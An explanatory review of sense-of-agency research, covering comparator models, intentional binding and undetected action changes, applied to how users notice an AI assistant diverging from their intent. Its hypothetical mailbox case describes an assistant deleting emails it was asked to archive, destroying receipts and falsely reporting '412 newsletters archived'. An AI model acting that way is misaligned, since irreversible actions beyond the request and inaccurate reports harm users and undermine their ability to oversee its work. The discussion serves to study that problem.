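# The sense of agency and how people notice when an AI assistant's actions stop matching their intent

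## What the sense of agency is, and what it means for an action to diverge from intent

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, outside events. A person who flips a light switch and sees the room brighten normally has this experience without thinking about it. It becomes noticeable when it fails, as in some neurological and psychiatric illnesses, and studies of such patients helped make it a subject of research. Software designers are also interested in it. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, cites a long-standing rule of interface design based on the idea that users want to feel in charge of a system and see it respond to their actions.

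A person can now type one sentence and leave an AI assistant to carry out dozens of steps. In a delegated action like this, a machine carries out a person's instruction and chooses some of the steps itself. A divergence is a mismatch between what the person wanted and what the machine does, did or reports. Whether the ordinary sense of agency helps people notice a divergence depends on what that sense registers.

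### Fact, feeling and judgement

The fact of agency is who did what. If a passenger presses the "close door" button in a lift but a timer shuts the door, the passenger didn't shut it, even if they feel that they did.

The feeling of agency is the background, unreflective part of the experience. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) describes it as an automatic registration of whether one is the agent, which requires no concepts. The judgement of agency is the explicit belief, formed on reflection, that one did or caused something. It builds on the feeling but also draws on context and background beliefs, so the two can differ. Someone alone in a room who presses a key and hears an unexpected sound may not feel that she made it, but she will probably still conclude that she did, because nobody else was there.

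The feeling of control can be wrong in both directions. Moore gives the button at a pedestrian crossing as an example of feeling control without having it. A survey in New York found that most of these buttons had no effect because timers changed the lights, yet most people who press them never notice. Some patients with schizophrenia make the opposite error and feel no control over movements they make themselves. One patient described fingers picking up a pen and said, "What they do is nothing to do with me."

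A person can also be sure of an action but unsure of its result. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, a paper on intentional action, gives the example of a soldier in a firing squad who knows whether he pulled the trigger, but may doubt whether his rifle held a live round or whether his bullet hit. The user of an AI assistant is in a similar position after pressing "send". They know they gave the instruction, but need other evidence to know everything that followed.

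Feeling that one caused a result is also separate from wanting it. Someone who knocks over a glass usually feels that she did it, although she never wanted to. If a colleague shuts a window just as she was wishing it closed, she gets what she wanted but doesn't feel that she did it. Whether an action diverges from her intent depends on what she wanted, not on whether she feels she did it.

### How researchers measure it

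The direct way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people about it. In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, something happens after a delay, and the participant rates how far the key press caused it or how much control she felt. Moore reports that these ratings are commonly higher when the delay is shorter. In other direct tasks, participants judge the movement itself. They watch a hand on a screen and say whether it is theirs, or say in which direction the experimenter has rotated the image of their movement.

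Ratings of control are easy to understand, but they can easily be biased. The review *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* mentions two ways this can happen. Participants may give the answer they think the experimenter expects, or knowing the outcome may change how much control they remember feeling. The second problem is a particular worry with delegated actions, because a user who has just discovered a loss may remember feeling less control than she would have reported a minute earlier.

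Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding, the perceived shortening of the interval between a voluntary action and its effect. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) introduced it in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, using an on-screen clock with one hand that completes a turn every 2.56 seconds.

In each trial, the participant starts the clock, lets the hand go round once, and presses a key with her right index finger whenever she likes. She hears a tone exactly 250 milliseconds later. If the hand is at 20 on the sixty-point dial when she presses the key, it will be almost at 26 when the tone sounds. The hand keeps moving for another second or two and stops at random, so she can't use its final position to work out where it was earlier. She then types in where the hand was when she pressed the key. In a separate block of trials, she does the same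 but reports where the hand was when she heard the tone.

Those reports mean little alone, because people misread a moving clock in their own ways. So she also completes baseline blocks, in which she either presses the key and no tone follows, or hears the tone without pressing the key. To calculate the shift for each event, the researchers subtract her average error in the baseline block from her average error in blocks with both the press and the tone. Haggard and colleagues tested nine people, with 40 trials in each block, and found the following averages in milliseconds. A positive error means participants placed the event later than it happened.

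| Event judged | Error when alone | Error when paired | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +6 | +21 | +15 |
| Tone after key press | +15 | −31 | −46 |
| Involuntary twitch | +83 | +56 | −27 |
| Tone after twitch | +15 | +46 | +31 |

Compared with baseline, participants perceived the key press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier. Together these shifts shortened the perceived interval by 61 milliseconds, so a real gap of 250 milliseconds seemed like 189 relative to baseline. That difference is about one and a half divisions on the dial, far too small for anyone to notice as it happens.

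The measure gets its name from the control condition, in which Haggard and colleagues made participants' fingers twitch by magnetically stimulating the part of the brain that drives movement. The tone followed at the same delay, but participants had not chosen to move, and the perceived times of the twitch and the tone moved further apart. When the magnet clicked without moving a muscle, the perceived times shifted by 8 milliseconds or less.

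Binding also weakened as the delay grew. In a second experiment with twelve students, when the delay stayed constant within a block, the perceived time of the tone shifted by 97 milliseconds when it followed the key press after 250 milliseconds, by 35 after 450 and by 11 after 650. An AI assistant may take minutes, so applying these results to its work means extrapolating far beyond the delays tested.

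A simpler version has no clock. The participant presses the key, hears the tone and estimates the interval between them in milliseconds. *Time for Action*, a study of how verbal cues affect binding, used this method. Because the method has no baseline blocks to correct for individual error, the study compared estimates only between experimental conditions, not with the actual intervals. If both intervals were 250 milliseconds and someone estimated 300 after one kind of action and 350 after another, the lower estimate would count as stronger binding.

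Wolpe and Rowe (2014), in *Beyond the "urge to move"*, value such measures because they do not require people to introspect about control. They also caution that binding can appear when people watch a machine produce a predictable sequence, so exactly what it measures is disputed. People's time estimates vary so much that Moore, Lagnado and colleagues, in *Feelings of control*, averaged them over several trials. A binding score therefore describes a condition in an experiment and cannot show whether a particular user noticed a particular mistake.

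### Goals, plans and movements

In *The phenomenology of action*, the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie (2008) divides intention into three levels that operate together while a person acts. Her division is one way to connect brief key presses with delegated tasks, which have many parts.

A distal intention sets the goal and the general plan, sometimes long in advance. *Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie, 2019) gives the example of deciding to attend a conference, which brings with it smaller goals such as arranging travel and paying the fee. A proximal intention fits the plan to the current situation and starts the action, such as booking a particular train on a particular web page. A motor intention specifies the movement, such as the path of a finger to a key, and works automatically on a very fine time scale.

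Each level also monitors the action differently. Motor intentions keep the movement smooth and precise. At the distal level, Pacherie distinguishes two kinds of control. Tracking control makes sure each step of the plan has succeeded before the next begins, and revises the plan if it cannot go ahead. Collateral control watches for unwanted side effects and changes the method, or abandons the action, to avoid them. Proximal intentions also exercise both kinds of control, over the immediate goal and what the person can currently perceive. Mylopoulos and Pacherie argue that the three levels together normally detect and reduce discrepancies as they emerge.

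That argument concerns a single person who holds all three levels. A person using a machine gives up some of them, and which ones depends on the machine. The assignments below are an interpretation of Pacherie's scheme, and real devices vary.

A brain-computer interface turns recorded brain activity into the movement of a cursor or a robotic hand. It takes over at the motor level, since the user still decides what to do and when, and a decoder produces the movement. Some prosthetic hands use shared control, in which the user and the machine both shape the same movement or action. The machine handles part of the motor level, and also part of the proximal level if it selects the grip. An autopilot moves the aircraft's controls and, in its more automated modes, also determines when to turn or level off, so it covers the motor level and much of the proximal level. The pilot still chooses the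 destination and the overall plan.

When a user gives an AI agent a goal, the agent breaks it into smaller goals, selects the tools and performs the operations. In Pacherie's scheme, working out the means to an end belongs to the distal level, so the agent takes over part of that level too. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, thinks generative AI can influence people even earlier, while they are forming a decision, because talking with the system affects which options seem available and how the trade-offs look. Kong also points out that researchers have mostly measured people's sense of control over outcomes, less often over movements, and almost never over the decision itself. The paper proposes a framework and a set of predictions, which experiments have not yet tested.

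### A request to tidy a mailbox

Suppose a user asks an assistant to archive the newsletters in her mailbox that are more than a year old, which would take them out of the inbox but keep them searchable. The assistant makes two separate errors. It deletes the newsletters instead of archiving them, and it also deletes some receipts from online shops.

Two things went wrong, and they differ in Pacherie's terms. Deleting the newsletters defeats the purpose of the request, because the user wanted to be able to find them again. Losing the receipts is a side effect, which falls under collateral control. If she had sorted the messages by hand, she would probably have seen a receipt among them and stopped.

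What she would need to check depends on how the failure came about. Four kinds of divergence are possible.

*The assistant misreads the request from the start.* It treats "archive" as "clear out" and counts every automated message from a company as a newsletter. It then carries out its plan perfectly, so checking each step against the plan wouldn't reveal the error, which is in the plan itself. The user would have to compare the assistant's reading of her request with what she meant, preferably before it moved or deleted any messages.

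*Execution departs from an agreed plan.* The assistant proposes to move 412 newsletters to the archive, and the user approves. Partway through, the mail service refuses to move a batch, and the assistant deletes it instead. The assistant also selects messages by sender, so it treats one shop's receipts as newsletters because they come from the same address as the shop's offers. The user can compare the steps with the plan she approved if she can see them.

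*The report misstates what was done.* The assistant deletes the messages but writes "412 newsletters archived". A false report can hide either of the failures above. It can also follow correct work, as when the assistant archives the right messages but reports that it deleted them, and the user investigates a loss that never happened. In both cases, the user can find out what was done only by checking the mailbox.

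*The user's wishes change midway.* While the assistant is working, the user remembers that one newsletter contains her membership records and decides she wants it left in the inbox. The assistant archives it, as she originally asked. It has made no mistake, but the result no longer matches what she wants, and only she can know this until she tells the assistant.

Any of these can be a silent divergence, one that produces no error message, failed check or other visible warning. The mail service will confirm each deletion as successful because it did delete the email. The user may not discover that receipts are missing until she needs one months later.

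### The question for delegated actions

Does the machinery that tells people "I did that" also warn them when a machine acting for them goes wrong?

There is some reason to hope so. On the leading account, that machinery includes a comparator, a process that compares the predicted result of an action with the observed result. The user with the missing receipts needs to make roughly the same kind of comparison. People can also feel agency over actions beyond their own bodies. Synofzik and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. Participants heard an instruction before each movement, and they reported a high degree of agency over movements they had not made.

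But if an accurate preview is enough to make someone else's movements feel like one's own, people might keep feeling in control of a smooth and plausible assistant even when it makes mistakes. The user in the example also sent no motor command to delete anything, so her brain had no detailed prediction of that deletion to check, and she may see only the assistant's own summary.

Experience with older forms of automation adds to the doubt. In *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) review evidence that operators have difficulty detecting failures in a system they supervise but no longer control directly. They suggest that a weakened sense of agency may be part of the reason, but acknowledge that the cognitive mechanisms are still poorly understood.

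## How the brain compares predicted and actual results

When a person turns her eyes to the left, the image of the room slides across the back of each eye, but the room seems to stay still. In the nineteenth century, the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain uses the command to the eye muscles to predict how the image will shift, then subtracts that shift before the person becomes aware of it. When a person gently presses the side of an eyelid, the eye moves without that command, so the brain predicts no shift and the room appears to jump. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, treats Helmholtz's idea as an early insight into agency. For both stable vision and a sense of agency, the brain has to separate the changes a person causes from those with some other cause.

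The psychologist Christopher Frith applied the idea to schizophrenia in 1992. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025) recounts how he tried to explain why some patients feel that an outside force controls their movements or thoughts. He attributed these feelings to a single faulty prediction mechanism. In this early version, the brain compares the intended movement with the predicted one before the movement has any effect, so it can correct a bad command in time. In later versions, which Frith developed with Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and Daniel Wolpert, the brain compares the prediction with the actual feedback. In 1998, the three applied the idea to tickling. They proposed that a touch feels weaker when people produce it themselves because the brain has predicted the touch and cancelled part of it.

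### The comparison step by step

Carruthers (2010), in *The case for the comparator model*, sets out the parts of the later version. Suppose a person reaches for a cup.

1. *Goal.* Her brain represents where the hand should end up, at the handle.
2. *Motor command.* It works out which muscle contractions would take the hand there.
3. *Copy of the command.* One copy goes to the muscles and another stays in the brain.
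4. *Forward model.* This internal model uses the second copy to predict the consequences of the command before feedback arrives.
5. *Predicted feedback.* The prediction covers what she should see and feel, such as her fingers meeting the handle.
6. *Actual feedback.* Signals arrive from her eyes, skin, muscles and joints.
7. *Subtraction.* The comparator takes the difference between the predicted and the actual feedback.
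8. *Attribution.* If the two match, she feels that she made the movement. If somebody knocks her arm, they don't match, and the movement doesn't feel like hers.

The brain also compares the goal with the actual feedback, which helps it learn better movements. A beginner at darts may throw badly, sense that the dart will miss, and watch it miss. Her prediction was right, so the throw still feels like her own even though she missed. The comparison in step 7 therefore helps the brain tell whether she made the movement, not whether she achieved her goal.

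The first part of the calculation has a simple form:

predicted feedback = f(state, command)

prediction error = observed feedback − predicted feedback

Here f is the forward model, and the state includes things like the position and speed of the arm when the command goes out.

Carruthers describes a strict version of the model, in which people feel agency only when the predicted and actual feedback are identical. Muscles and senses vary a little from one movement to the next, so an exact match would be very rare. A more practical comparator would tolerate errors of the usual size:

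register a mismatch if |prediction error| ÷ expected spread > threshold

The expected spread is the standard deviation of the error when nothing has gone wrong. It comes from the vagueness of the prediction and the noise in the senses. If these are independent, the spread is the square root of the sum of their variances.

These invented figures show how much the spread matters. In both cases the hand lands 3 centimetres from where the forward model predicted, and the threshold is 2.

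| | Precise prediction | Vague prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the prediction | 0.6 cm | 3.9 cm |
| Spread of the senses | 0.8 cm | 0.8 cm |
| Total expected spread | 1.0 cm | 4.0 cm |
| Error ÷ total spread | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Mismatch registered? | Yes | No |

Sharper senses would barely help in the second case, because the spread comes mainly from the prediction. Even with perfect vision, it would be 3.9 centimetres.

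A lower threshold would detect more errors but also raise more false alarms. Suppose ordinary errors follow a bell curve and a disturbance pushes the hand a further 3 centimetres off. With a threshold of 2, the comparator would detect the disturbance about 84% of the time under the precise prediction and 11% under the vague one, and would raise a false alarm on about 5% of undisturbed movements. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would catch the 3-centimetre error in the table under the vague prediction, but nearly half of all undisturbed movements would then set off an alarm.

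The same arithmetic applies to expectations beyond movement. Suppose the user who asked an assistant to archive her old newsletters expects about 400 of them, give or take 10. If the assistant reports archiving 460, that differs from her estimate by six times her margin. If her margin were 100, 460 would be well within the range she expected. This is an analogy, as research on movement doesn't show that people check an assistant's report this way.

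### What a match leaves unexplained

When a prediction is correct, the error is zero, and Haggard asks how the absence of a signal could give anyone a positive experience of being in control. People also enjoy the results of their actions instead of cancelling them out. Someone who bakes a soufflé expects to taste it, and may well celebrate when they do.

Other critics have looked for people who feel agency even though part of the comparison is missing. Carruthers discusses two patients, known as I.W. and G.L., who lost their sense of touch and limb position from about the mouth down after viral infections. Both still feel that they control their bodies, though G.L. sometimes feels that she is imposing commands on her body as if it were a machine. Daniel Wegner, a psychologist who doubted that the motor system produces the feeling of agency, took such cases as evidence that the feeling doesn't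 depend on bodily feedback.

Carruthers replies that both patients watch their movements closely, so they still have visual feedback for the comparison. When G.L. saw a video of herself gesturing as she talked, she said she hadn't felt in control of those gestures at the time. That fits the comparator model, but it is one patient's recollection, and Carruthers asks for more systematic tests. The model also doesn't require people to be aware of the feedback. People can adjust a movement to correct for a distortion they never notice, so the brain must be using information that doesn't reach awareness.

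In Wegner and colleagues' 2004 "helping hands" study, people felt agency over another person's hands while keeping their own arms still. This result is harder to explain, because the experiment seems to remove the prediction. Carruthers describes the study's control groups in *A Metacognitive Model of the Feeling of Agency over Bodily Actions*. A hidden helper followed instructions given over headphones, such as to make the OK sign with both hands. Some participants heard the same instructions, while others heard nothing or an instruction for a different movement. Those who heard the matching instructions reported more agency over the helper's movements than either of the other groups.

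Participants may have made tiny movements, which would have given them something to predict. Wegner and colleagues tested this by asking some participants to copy the instructed movement with their arms still at their sides, and others to tap their legs. Copying raised the ratings, but tapping made no difference compared with having no instruction to move, even though it should have interfered with any tiny matching movements. The feeling therefore doesn't seem to depend on such movements. It was also modest. Carruthers calls it weak, although Synofzik and colleagues described a high degree of agency. The evidence also consists of ratings, which have their usual biases.

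### Prediction and inference after the fact

According to Wegner's own explanation, people feel that they willed an action if they had a thought before it that was consistent with it, and if no other cause seems more plausible. On this view, which leaves out the motor system, people infer after an event that they caused it, much as they infer the causes of other events.

Researchers used intentional binding to test the two accounts against each other. *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency* (Moore and Obhi, 2012) describes an experiment that James Moore and Patrick Haggard published in 2008. Participants did the clock task and judged only the time of their key press. The key produced a tone on 75% of trials in one condition and 50% in the other.

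On trials without a tone, participants perceived the press as later in the 75% condition than in the 50% condition. Since no sound had occurred, the shift must have come from expecting one. In the 50% condition, where the tone was unpredictable, participants perceived the press as later when a tone followed than when it didn't. The sound therefore changed the perceived time of a press that had already happened. Moore and Haggard concluded that both prediction and after-the-fact inference contribute to binding. The effect of expectation appeared only when the previous trial had produced a tone.

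Other experiments support both parts of that conclusion. For prediction, Moore and Obhi report that Engbert and Wohlschläger also found that participants perceived their press as later when a tone was likely (80% of trials) than when it was unlikely (20%), whether or not the tone sounded. The difference disappeared when the movement was passive. For inference, *It's Not My Fault* (2012) linked the outcomes of key presses to winning or losing money. The wins and losses came in random order, so participants couldn't predict them when they pressed, but binding was still weaker after losses.

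In 2009, Moore, Wegner and Haggard also found a sign of how the two processes work together. Participants heard a high or low tone, moved, and then heard another tone. Binding was stronger when the two tones matched, and this effect was larger when the movement was passive than when it was voluntary. People seem to rely more on external cues when the motor system provides little information.

### Weighing several cues

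In 2008, Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen proposed a two-step account of the sense of agency. First, the brain weighs several indicators of agency to produce a feeling of agency. The comparator's output is one of these indicators, but others can outweigh it. The brain then turns that feeling into a judgement of agency.

In a later version, Synofzik and colleagues weight the cues by Bayesian principles, which means that a more reliable cue counts for more. In the simplest form of this rule, each cue's weight depends on its variance, the square of its spread:

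weight of a cue = (1 ÷ its variance) ÷ (the sum of 1 ÷ variance over all cues)

combined estimate = the sum of each cue's value × its weight

Suppose a person presses a key, hears a sound, and has two cues to how much she caused it, on a scale from 0 to 100. In this made-up example, her motor prediction gives an estimate of 90 with a spread of 10, and the surrounding situation gives an estimate of 30 with a spread of 30. The motor cue gets a weight of 0.9 and the situation 0.1, so the combined estimate is 84. If a noisy connection raises the spread of the motor cue to 90, the weights swap and the combined estimate falls to 36. The same two estimates could therefore leave someone feeling in charge on one occasion and not on another.

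In 2010 Carruthers objected that a theory like this may be impossible to test, because researchers who are free to choose the weights after seeing the results can fit almost any finding. Reliability weighting partly answers this, because researchers can measure the spread of a cue separately and then predict its weight. Carruthers later accepted that Synofzik and colleagues had greatly reduced the problem, but still preferred a simpler account with two cues. One is how smoothly the action goes, which comes from the comparator. The other is whether the outcome fits the person's earlier intention, which needs no motor prediction. This second cue could explain why participants felt some agency over the helping hands, which did what the instructions had led them to expect.

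Only the second cue could still work when a machine carries out the whole task. It requires the person to have a clear intention and see the true outcome.

*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* (2019) takes a related approach, adapting a model of ventriloquism, in which people hear a voice as coming from a puppet's moving mouth. It treats agency as a person's confidence in what she perceived of an action and its outcome, and in whether these perceptions fit the hypothesis that the action caused the outcome. This makes agency a matter of degree, as people usually experience it. But a person can be confident and wrong about her agency, just as she can be about where the puppet's voice comes from.

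### Shrinking errors and regular patterns

Some philosophers answer Haggard's puzzle about zero error by looking at how errors change over time. In predictive-processing theories, the brain constantly makes predictions and works to reduce their errors. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* describes a version in which the sense of agency comes from overcoming errors as an action unfolds. Someone crossing rocky ground keeps adjusting her steps to small surprises, and she feels in control because the adjustments work. On this view, the sense of agency combines a sense of effort, which grows as the action strays from its goal, with a sense of efficacy, which comes from seeing the action go as predicted.

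One proposal is that the sense of agency arises as a person reduces the error between predicted and actual results. A falling error gives the brain a signal that the absence of error does not. The proposal fits learning a musical instrument better than flipping a light switch, where there is hardly any error to reduce and people still feel that they turned on the light. If it is right, a user who gets only the finished result from an AI agent has no errors to correct along the way and misses part of what normally makes an action feel like her own. Nobody has shown this for AI agents, and the proposal itself rests largely on philosophical argument.

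Wen and Haggard proposed another addition in 2020, arguing that the brain has two separable ways of computing agency, one that detects prediction errors and one that detects regularities. For example, if a user holds a computer mouse sideways and pushes it away from her, the pointer goes to the right, so her first predictions are badly wrong. But the pointer moves whenever she moves the mouse, and its direction is always off by the same angle, so she can soon tell that she controls it. Haggard notes that in the few experiments with such complex arrangements, the sense of agency typically rises with the correlation between action and outcome.

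However, regularity is a poor guide to whether an outcome is right. An assistant that deletes messages every time its user asks it to archive them produces a regular outcome, but the wrong one.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2025, *Psychological Bulletin*) is the largest recent test of prediction against inference. It combines 75 published studies that used the clock method and analyses the two parts of binding separately. In action binding, people perceive an action as happening later than it did, and in outcome binding, they perceive its result as happening earlier than it did.

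Action binding had a modest effect size, which was larger when the action was more voluntary. Outcome binding had a large effect size, which also depended on how voluntary the action was, as well as on which sense the outcome involved, whether the outcome was pleasant or unpleasant, and how long it took to arrive.

Zhao and colleagues then ran a second meta-analysis, of 48 brain-imaging studies that had measured agency in other ways. The cerebellum and two areas involved in preparing movement formed a network that responded to how voluntary an action was, and the researchers think this network may support both kinds of binding. Other areas responded to the value of the outcome or to the delay, and the researchers link these only to outcome binding. Scientists often propose the cerebellum as the site of the forward model. *The neural network of sensory attenuation*, a separate meta-analysis,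 also found that part of the cerebellum was more active when people produced a sensation themselves than when it came from outside.

These results favour a mixed account, because it is hard to explain the strong effect of voluntary movement with a purely retrospective theory, or the effect of a pleasant outcome with a purely motor one. The link to particular brain areas is indirect because none of the imaging studies measured binding. The behavioural analysis covers only published studies, so it will overstate the effects if researchers tend to leave null results unpublished.

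According to *Influence of arousal on intentional binding*, an earlier meta-analysis by Tanaka and colleagues (2019) also found a difference between the two parts, with action binding depending more on whether people can control when the outcome occurs and outcome binding more on whether they can predict it. Neither meta-analysis settles whether binding measures the experience of agency.

### Does binding track intention or causation?

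People may perceive an action and its result as closer together in time because they intended the result, or simply because they believe the action caused it. In most experiments, participants both intend the result and believe the action caused it. Causal belief clearly matters. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* cites work in which this binding effect disappeared once participants came to believe that the two events were unconnected. Researchers disagree about whether intention adds anything.

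In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to test whether binding, the perceived shortening of the interval between an action and its result, requires an intentional action. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a recording of their own virtual hand pressing it, or saw the button go down by itself. A tone followed, and they estimated the interval. Binding was as strong when they watched the hand as when they pressed the button themselves, and weaker when the button moved alone. Participants still reported more agency when they pressed the button than when they watched the hand press it.

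In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) tried to repeat this in three experiments with 26 people each. The real intervals were 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds. The table gives participants' average estimates in milliseconds, where a lower number means stronger binding.

| Experiment | Pressed the button | Watched a hand press it | Button moved alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals presented in blocks | 271 | 335 | 308 |
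| Intervals in random order | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| Random order, own recorded hand | 378 | 410 | 411 |

In all three experiments, participants gave clearly shorter estimates when they pressed the button than when they watched. The third followed the original most closely, and Wiesing and Zimmermann suggest that less precise hand tracking may explain the earlier result. They conclude that binding depends on intention.

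Their comparison can't fully support that conclusion, because participants who pressed the button also moved their hands. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, point out that movement alone can distort the perception of time. In their study, participants pressed a key and saw a colour change in every trial. In the agency condition, a white picture turned yellow after the press. In the comparison condition, the picture had already been changing colour at random, so its last change seemed likely to have happened anyway. Participants then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the interval had lasted.

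The 40 participants gave average responsibility ratings of 79% in the agency condition and 26% in the comparison condition. They underestimated the interval by 131 milliseconds in the first and 143 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about seven times more likely if there was no binding effect than if there was one of the usual size. In an earlier experiment with the same pictures, Gutzeit and colleagues used the more common comparison, in which participants only watch, and found the usual binding, which suggests the method could detect it.

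One possible objection is that the key press triggered the last colour change in both conditions, so participants may have kept some sense of having caused it. Gutzeit and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of participants with the lowest ratings in the comparison condition, who averaged 5% there and 90% in the agency condition. They still found no difference in binding between the conditions, but the evidence was weak because the group had only ten people.

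The original clock experiments have a similar problem because participants knew when they were about to press the key but couldn't tell when the magnet would make their finger twitch. When Kirsch and colleagues made the timing equally predictable, they no longer found a difference between voluntary and involuntary movements, according to Gutzeit and colleagues. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (2012) also casts doubt on the role of the forward model. Binding was no stronger when participants could predict exactly which tone they would hear, so control over when a tone occurs may be enough to produce binding.

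Binding may instead come from merging two uncertain estimates of time, which would not require any experience of agency. When people treat a press and a tone as parts of one event, the less certain time would shift further towards the more certain one, under the same cue-weighting rule. In the original 2002 experiment, the tone shifted about three times as far as the press, which fits this explanation if people know the time of their own press more precisely.

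The two ways of measuring binding may not measure the same thing. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 study by Siebertz and Jansen, who found no correlation between people's scores on the clock task and on interval estimation. Averages can also hide large differences between people. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, examined individual scores in two datasets whose averages showed the usual pattern. In one, 15 of 35 people had a shift in the wrong direction for either the action or the outcome, and in the other, 11 of 20 did.

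Intentional binding matches people's ratings of agency just as unevenly. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) reports that binding fell as people learned a task, although people generally report more agency when they perform better. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026), by contrast, participants who said they had meant to press a button during a joint task gave shorter time estimates than those who denied it, but comparisons between the experiment's conditions showed no convincing binding.

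Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) found more compression after passive movements than after active ones at delays of 400 and 600 milliseconds, the reverse of binding, and concluded that participants had no implicit sense of agency. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) argues that treating binding as a measure of the implicit sense of agency is a misinterpretation. If that is right, the reversed result reflects how participants perceived time, and they may have felt fully in control.

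## What people miss when their own actions are altered

Researchers test whether people notice when an action goes wrong by secretly changing its result. Most of these experiments alter a movement while the person is making it, when corrections take a fraction of a second. Others alter the result of a choice, which resembles delegation more closely because the person says what she wants and somebody else delivers it.

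### Crooked movements that look straight

In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects* (Fourneret and Jeannerod, 1998), 13 people tried to draw lines straight ahead with a stylus on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and reflected the line from a computer screen. On some trials, the computer tilted the displayed line left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. Participants moved their hands the opposite way, so the line they saw still ran straight ahead.

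After each trial, participants said which way they thought their hand had moved. They greatly underestimated how far it had strayed, and nine of the 13 got the direction wrong. Over a 20-centimetre line, a 10-degree tilt takes the hand about 3.5 centimetres to one side. In a second session, participants closed their eyes and drew the direction instead of describing it. Their answers were still poor, so the problem wasn't just putting a movement into words.

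Even when people notice a change, they can start correcting for it before they are aware of it. In a 1991 study by Castiello and colleagues, a target jumped while people were reaching for it, and they began adjusting their movement about 300 milliseconds before they became aware of the jump.

Later studies differ on how large a tilt has to be before people notice it. *Misdirected attentional focus in functional tremor* puts the limit for healthy people at about 14 degrees. Its own experiment added one degree on each trial until the participant spontaneously noticed. In *Exploring the time window for causal inference*, the tilt varied at random up to 17.5 degrees either way, and when interviewed afterwards, no participant reported noticing it. In *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people tracking a target couldn't tell a 20-degree rotation from none, although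 it made their tracking worse. They did notice a 60-degree rotation. For walking, *Visual capture of gait during redirected walking* cites thresholds of 10 to 15 degrees over 1.5 metres, which would put a walker 26 to 40 centimetres off course.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of noticing. A person may sense that something is odd without being able to say what, and an interview at the end will miss anything she has forgotten. *Awareness of Sensorimotor Adaptation to Visual Rotations of Different Size* (Werner, van Aken and colleagues, 2015) used a procedure that separates what people have learned knowingly from what they have learned without awareness. Awareness increased as the rotation went from 20 to 60 degrees, so it may rise gradually rather than begin at a single cut-off angle.

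People also miss small changes because their own movements vary. *Did I do that?* (Gaffin-Cahn, Hudson and Landy, 2019) treats detection as a decision about whether an error on the screen came from oneself or from the experimenter. A reach that lands slightly to the left could have either cause, so the comparator again has to allow for the expected spread in a person's movements.

In the line-drawing task, being unaware did little harm because people corrected their hand movements anyway. Someone who has delegated a task makes no such corrections, so an error she doesn't notice will remain unless the machine or another person catches it.

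### Typists who believed the screen

In 2010, the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump studied a more familiar action, typing. Skilled typists copied words that appeared one at a time, and saw what they had typed on the screen. Sometimes the program inserted a mistake into a word they had typed correctly, and sometimes it silently corrected a mistake they had made.

When Logan and Crump asked the typists about their performance, the typists mostly went by the screen, accepting blame for the inserted mistakes and taking credit for the corrected words. But their typing slowed just after their real mistakes, as typists' normally does, even when the screen showed the word correctly, and it didn't slow after the inserted ones. Logan and Crump concluded that typists have two ways of detecting errors, one based on the keystrokes and one on what appears on the screen.

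In a further experiment, the researchers told typists that the computer might insert or correct errors. The typists were then fairly good at recognising the inserted mistakes, but still tended to take credit for the corrections. People have a reason to ask how a word got there only when it is misspelt.

Veillette (2025), in *Sense of Agency Across Scales and Implications for Self-Awareness*, describes experiments in which people said one word and heard themselves saying another. They often failed to notice, and when asked what they had said, some repeated the word they had heard. Veillette worries about speech devices for paralysed people that use a language model to fill in what the device can't decode from the brain. If the user accepts the model's words as her own, the device could replace what she meant to say without her knowing.

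Typists also get information from their fingers, though it seldom affects what they report. A person who delegates a letter to an AI assistant doesn't press the keys, so she would have to rely on looking at the screen, the kind of checking that misled the typists.

### When better results increase felt control

The silent corrections improved the typists' results. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) tested how such hidden help affects the feeling of being in control. They asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square in one corner of a screen as quickly as possible. Each brief press of the left or right key turned the dot by 10 degrees, after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds.

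In half of the 60 trials, the program carried out every command. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90 degrees of the target, the program dropped commands that would have turned it away. The students didn't know about this help, though the researchers had told them that the dot might sometimes respond late or be out of their control. After each trial, the students rated their control from 1 to 9.

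| Delay | Commands ignored in assisted trials | Felt control compared with unassisted trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No clear difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Higher |

At the longest delay, the program ignored half of the students' commands, and the students felt more in control. Only one of the 17 noticed that the program ignored many commands when the dot was heading for the target.

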